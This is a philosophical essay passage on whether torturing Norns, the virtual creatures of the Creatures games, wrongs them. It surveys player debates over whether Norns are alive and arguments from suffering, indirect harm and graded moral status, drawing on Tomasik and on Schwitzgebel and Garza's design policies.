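Torturing a Norn could be a direct wrong, meaning a wrong to the Norn itself, which requires that Norns have moral status. It could also be an indirect wrong because of its effects on people, such as making the torturer crueller. AntiNorn's critics mostly accused him of a direct wrong, and many of them started from the idea that Norns were alive.

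### Rights for anything alive

Critics of the torture argued that Norns are alive, that living things have rights, and that torture violates those rights. Mackie describes players debating whether Norns were alive "and therefore had any rights", as though being alive were enough to have rights.

Even the first step, deciding whether Norns are alive, was difficult. In 2005 nornagon revived Grand's old question in the thread *Are they alive?*, and emmel cast half a vote each way. nornagon voted no, arguing that living things learn in unexpected ways and that nobody would find Norns planting seeds or harvesting grain. Another player, bd, thought the programmers had fixed too much in advance, and added that a living thing must take energy from its surroundings, which some mutant Norns can survive without doing.

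Thomas Boschloo proposed a test modelled on Alan Turing's, in which an interrogator at a terminal tries to tell a computer from a human by asking questions. In his version, people would control some Norns, with only a Norn's senses and actions available to them, and the computer would run the others. He argued that if an observer couldn't tell which were which, anyone who said the computer's Norns were not alive would have to say the same of the people, which is absurd, so the Norns must be alive.

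bd replied that a person can also sit at a console and imitate a rock. By Boschloo's reasoning, the rock would be alive. In Turing's test the machine has to rise to the human's level, whereas in Boschloo's the human sinks to the Norn's. Boschloo granted this but still believed that Norns were very simple life forms, without knowing how to prove it. The test would have been little use against AntiNorn anyway. A person operating a Norn could make it cower when the hand slapped it and feel nothing.

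Later in *Are they alive?*, bd suggested defining life first and then checking whether Norns fit. emmel saw little point in adjusting a test to suit the result, and doubted that anything virtual could have a metabolism, though Grand thought Norns had one.

Even if he was right, the second step fails, because plants are alive too. A player called The Triad had brought up plants only to show that life doesn't require a brain, but they are a bigger problem for the claim about rights. Few people think a gardener violates a dandelion's rights by pulling it up. Boschloo couldn't bear to kill a jumping spider but happily dropped ants from a third-floor flat, without ever doubting that the ants were alive.

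Some philosophers extend moral concern to all living things. Paul Taylor held that every organism has a good of its own, which people can promote or harm whether or not the organism feels anything. In an essay on game characters on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik notes that Taylor left open whether self-regulating machines have such a good. A defender of Norns could try to extend Taylor's view to them, but it would give a Norn no stronger claim to moral concern than a plant has.

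Mackie sees a puzzle in this case, because Norns can be tortured only if they are alive, and if they are alive, they should perhaps have rights against torture. But a victim of torture must be able to suffer, and some living things, such as cabbages, cannot.

### Suffering without trauma

One player accepted that Norns were alive and that they suffered, and still concluded that "it's fine to torture them". The argument appears in Abnormal Diversity's *My Thoughts On Norn Torture*, a 2011 post by the blogger who was backing Grand's later work:

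1. Torture makes a Norn suffer while it lasts.
2. Most of the suffering that torture causes in other creatures comes from the trauma afterwards.
3. Trauma depends on mental abilities that Norns lack, above all classical conditioning.
4. Torture therefore does Norns no lasting harm, and is permissible.

Ivan Pavlov found classical conditioning in dogs, which came to salivate at a bell if it always rang before they got food. Fear can spread in the same way, so that an animal becomes terrified of a room where someone once hurt it. In operant conditioning, reward or punishment makes an animal more or less likely to repeat an action. The blogger held that Norns are capable only of operant conditioning, so a tortured Norn might pick up some odd habits, but once it had calmed down it would be no more distressed than a Norn whose owner had always been kind.

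The published design largely supports this. A slap changes the connections through which a Norn chooses its actions, while its genes determine what raises its fear. A slapped Norn can therefore learn to back away from a toy without becoming afraid of it. This limit may come from the standard genes rather than the program. Genes can make a change in the brain release a chemical, so a breeder might be able to write a gene that raises fear whenever a Norn decides to retreat. A Norn that had learned to retreat from toys would then be afraid near them.

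The blogger also ruled out learned helplessness, arguing that it requires a running tally of what one has tried, but this is less convincing. A Norn's connections keep a crude tally of how each action has turned out, which is how AntiNorn's constant slapping could make his Norns withdrawn. According to the post, Norns in *Creatures 3* can also learn to dislike particular individuals, which sounds rather like the lasting emotional effect they are supposed to lack.

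Still, an ordinary Norn probably can't be traumatised as a dog can. The bigger problem is that torture can be wrong even if it causes no trauma. Suppose a surgeon has an anaesthetic available but gives the patient a drug that only erases memory. The patient screams throughout the operation, but afterwards is cheerful and remembers nothing. The surgeon has plainly wronged the patient, because the pain was bad while it lasted.

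The blogger half admits this by writing that torture without lasting effects would be "much less problematic", not that it would be fine. The post then compares torture with the suffering Norns already undergo when they are punished by their owners, go hungry or eat something rotten. But that suffering teaches a Norn to look after itself. A parent may let a toddler fall over while learning to walk, but that doesn't make it acceptable to push the toddler over for fun.

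The argument also doesn't cover some of the worst things torturers did. A Norn with genes for permanent fear or pain never gets the chance to calm down, so it doesn't matter whether it could otherwise have recovered.

If Norns suffer, their lack of trauma makes torturing them less bad but still harmful. The blogger assumed that they suffer, but neither the post nor the published design shows that they do. If they don't suffer, torturing them doesn't directly wrong them, regardless of what they can learn.

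### What cruelty does to people

A minority of players worried about real animals rather than the Norns' rights. According to the Creatures Wiki, they argued that abusing animals in a game, or things that resembled them, would desensitise players to violence. They also thought adults like AntiNorn encouraged a violent mindset in younger visitors to their sites. They respected AntiNorn's choice to play as he liked and objected only to children's unrestricted access to such sites, since filtering software might not block a site about a game.

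Immanuel Kant gave a similar reason for being kind to dogs. He thought that people owed animals nothing directly, but that cruelty to animals hardened people towards one another. This argument can apply to Norns even if they feel nothing, but only if cruelty to them has the same effect on people.

The wiki's article cites evidence that violent criminals often began by abusing animals, and research linking violent games to aggressive thoughts and behaviour. The first point proves little, because most people who mistreat an animal may never attack a person, and those who do both may have been cruel from the start. Tomasik notes that some studies find that violent games cause real aggression and others find no such effect. In 2020 the American Psychological Association said that violent games had a small link to aggression such as yelling and pushing, but that there was too little evidence to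 blame them for violence. Shooting an enemy soldier in a game is also quite different from spending weeks making a trusting creature afraid, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

AntiNorn's own case does little to support the argument. Nothing in his interview suggests that he hurt real animals, and the worst reported behaviour towards a person was the threats, which came from people who loved Norns. Eagle Woman's worry about children was more modest and easier to defend. A child who is fond of Norns may be upset to see one beaten, whether or not the Norn feels it. That is a good reason to keep such a site out of a ring of links that children use, though "emotional child abuse" was a strong term for upsetting a child in this way.

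### A tiny amount of moral status

Tomasik thinks game characters matter for their own sake, but only "a tiny amount". He reasons that animals and game characters both consist of simple physical parts that feel nothing by themselves. Animals are vastly more complex, but he sees no point at which sentience suddenly appears. Anyone who cares a lot about animals therefore has reason to care a little about the more elaborate characters. He writes that if human sentience is a boulder, a game character's might be "a grain of sand". He ranks game characters roughly with plants, and thinks a few might approach the simplest insects.

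He doesn't mention Norns, but his criteria would give them more weight than most game characters. He gives more weight to agents that learn from reward and punishment and can represent an experience as good or bad. He thought most game characters could not do this, but Norns had been doing something similar since 1996. He also gives a recording less weight than a running game, because nothing in a recording is reacting. By that standard, AntiNorn's pictures mattered less than his downloads, since every imported copy of Slave could go through her troubles again.

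Tomasik also considers whether such small amounts add up. Some people believe that no number of pinpricks could be as bad as one person's torture, because pains below a certain threshold don't count. That might seem to exclude game characters altogether. He replies that a character's low weight reflects its simplicity and doesn't mean that its pain is mild. Let *w* be the weight a being deserves for its complexity, *S* how badly it is suffering by its own standards, and *T* the threshold. He proposes

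total = the sum of *w* × *S* for every being whose *S* is greater than *T*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tortured Norn has a weight of 0.0001 and a suffering of 80, and that the threshold is 10. Its suffering is above the threshold, so it adds 0.008 to the total. A million such Norns add 8,000, as much as 100 people who each have a weight of 1 and a suffering of 80. If the threshold applied to weight times suffering (*w* × *S*) instead, each Norn's 0.008 would be below 10, and the million Norns would add nothing to the total.

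The main objection is that a difference of degree can still contain a threshold. Water warms gradually but boils at a particular temperature, and sentience might likewise be absent below some level of complexity. Tomasik answers that consciousness is something we attribute to physical systems, so how much of it we see in them is up to us. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about whether a slap hurts a Norn will reject that. They might still give Norns a little weight because there is a small chance that Norns suffer, but that is a different argument, because it allows that a Norn's pain could matter a good deal if it is real.

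Tomasik's view also applies to a very wide range of things. Searle argued that if we stop distinguishing real goals from apparent ones, we must say that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth. Tomasik accepts this, though many readers will take it as a reason to reject his view. He doesn't rank game characters near the top of the world's moral problems, and on his view torturing one Norn is a very small wrong.

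### Who has cited the case

Writers who have returned to AntiNorn have been more interested in the players than in whether he wronged his Norns. Frauenfelder reprinted his interview with AntiNorn in The Magnet after talking to Mark Stramaglia, whose artificial-life game *Vilmonic* was "heavily influenced" by Norns. Frauenfelder thought the interview raised interesting questions about how people relate to "increasingly life-like software", and left his readers to answer them.

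AntiNorn tortured Norns in a game that taught players to nurture them. In his 2009 thesis, Mackie asks whether AntiNorn was resisting the culture around the game. He concludes that AntiNorn stayed within that culture, because torturing Norns makes sense only to people who already regard them as something like living creatures. Mackie takes no position on whether they really are alive. His point about the culture is persuasive, since AntiNorn needed an audience that cared about Norns.

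According to Mackie, the media scholar Sarah Kember discussed the affair in a 2003 book on artificial life, which includes an interview with Grand on the subject. She found that the newsgroup's arguments about torture were tied to arguments about whether Norns were alive. Kim's 2005 conference paper also used the case.

Tomasik's essay shows no sign of influence from the Norn torture controversy. Neither does the work of the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who never mention Norns but whose ideas apply closely to them.

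### Creatures that are easy to love

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that an artificial being with a mind like ours would deserve the same moral consideration as a human being. Its makers and owners might owe it even more than they owe a human stranger, because they would be responsible for its existence and character. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a game like *The Sims* with conscious inhabitants. Whoever ran it would in effect be their god, with a god's duty not to let them suffer needlessly. Slave called AntiNorn's hand "God", and if she had been conscious, he would have had the same duty to her.

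They assume that no such being existed when they wrote, and worry about machines that merely seem to deserve concern. Schwitzgebel once watched ASIMO, a small humanoid robot made by Honda, perform at Disneyland. He thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it, though he might enjoy shooting his laptop, which he considers no less conscious. They therefore propose an "Emotional Alignment Design Policy", under which designers should make artificial beings that ordinary users care about as much as the beings deserve. Otherwise a passenger might save a robot that cries for help and let a stranger drown.

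Schwitzgebel and Garza do not apply this policy to Norns, but Norns are a good test of it. Grand made them easy to see as people, and the publishers went further. Mackie records that they advertised "Digital DNA Enclosed" on the first game's box and told buyers that the Norns' "life is in your hands". Players could register a birth, keep a photo album and write a few words on a tombstone. Richard Dawkins, who endorsed the game, called Norns "quasi-conscious little pets". By *Creatures 3*, the publishers claimed on the box only that Norns behaved as though they were really alive.

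If Norns feel nothing, all this invited more concern than they deserved. That alone doesn't violate the policy, because Schwitzgebel and Garza worry about people giving up something important for a machine's sake. They see nothing wrong with paying to mend a treasured toy, and spending an evening nursing Slave is much the same. They also suggest an exception for toys that teach children to care about others, as long as the children later learn that the toys don't need it. Threatening to torture a man over a Norn is much more serious, but the policy concerns the reactions of normal users, and most players seem to have loved their Norns without making threats.

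If Norns do feel, their charm is good design because it encourages owners to treat them well. Confused Norns would then be the badly designed ones, because their reversed expressions could lead a kind owner to hurt them.

A designer who doesn't know which of these is true can't tell whether a creature is too lovable or not lovable enough, so Schwitzgebel and Garza add a second policy of making only beings whose moral status is clear. They would probably class Norns as clearly deserving no substantial concern. Grand, however, hoped his creatures would make people wonder whether it was all right to be cruel to them, and a designer who followed the second policy would try to avoid raising much doubt of that kind.
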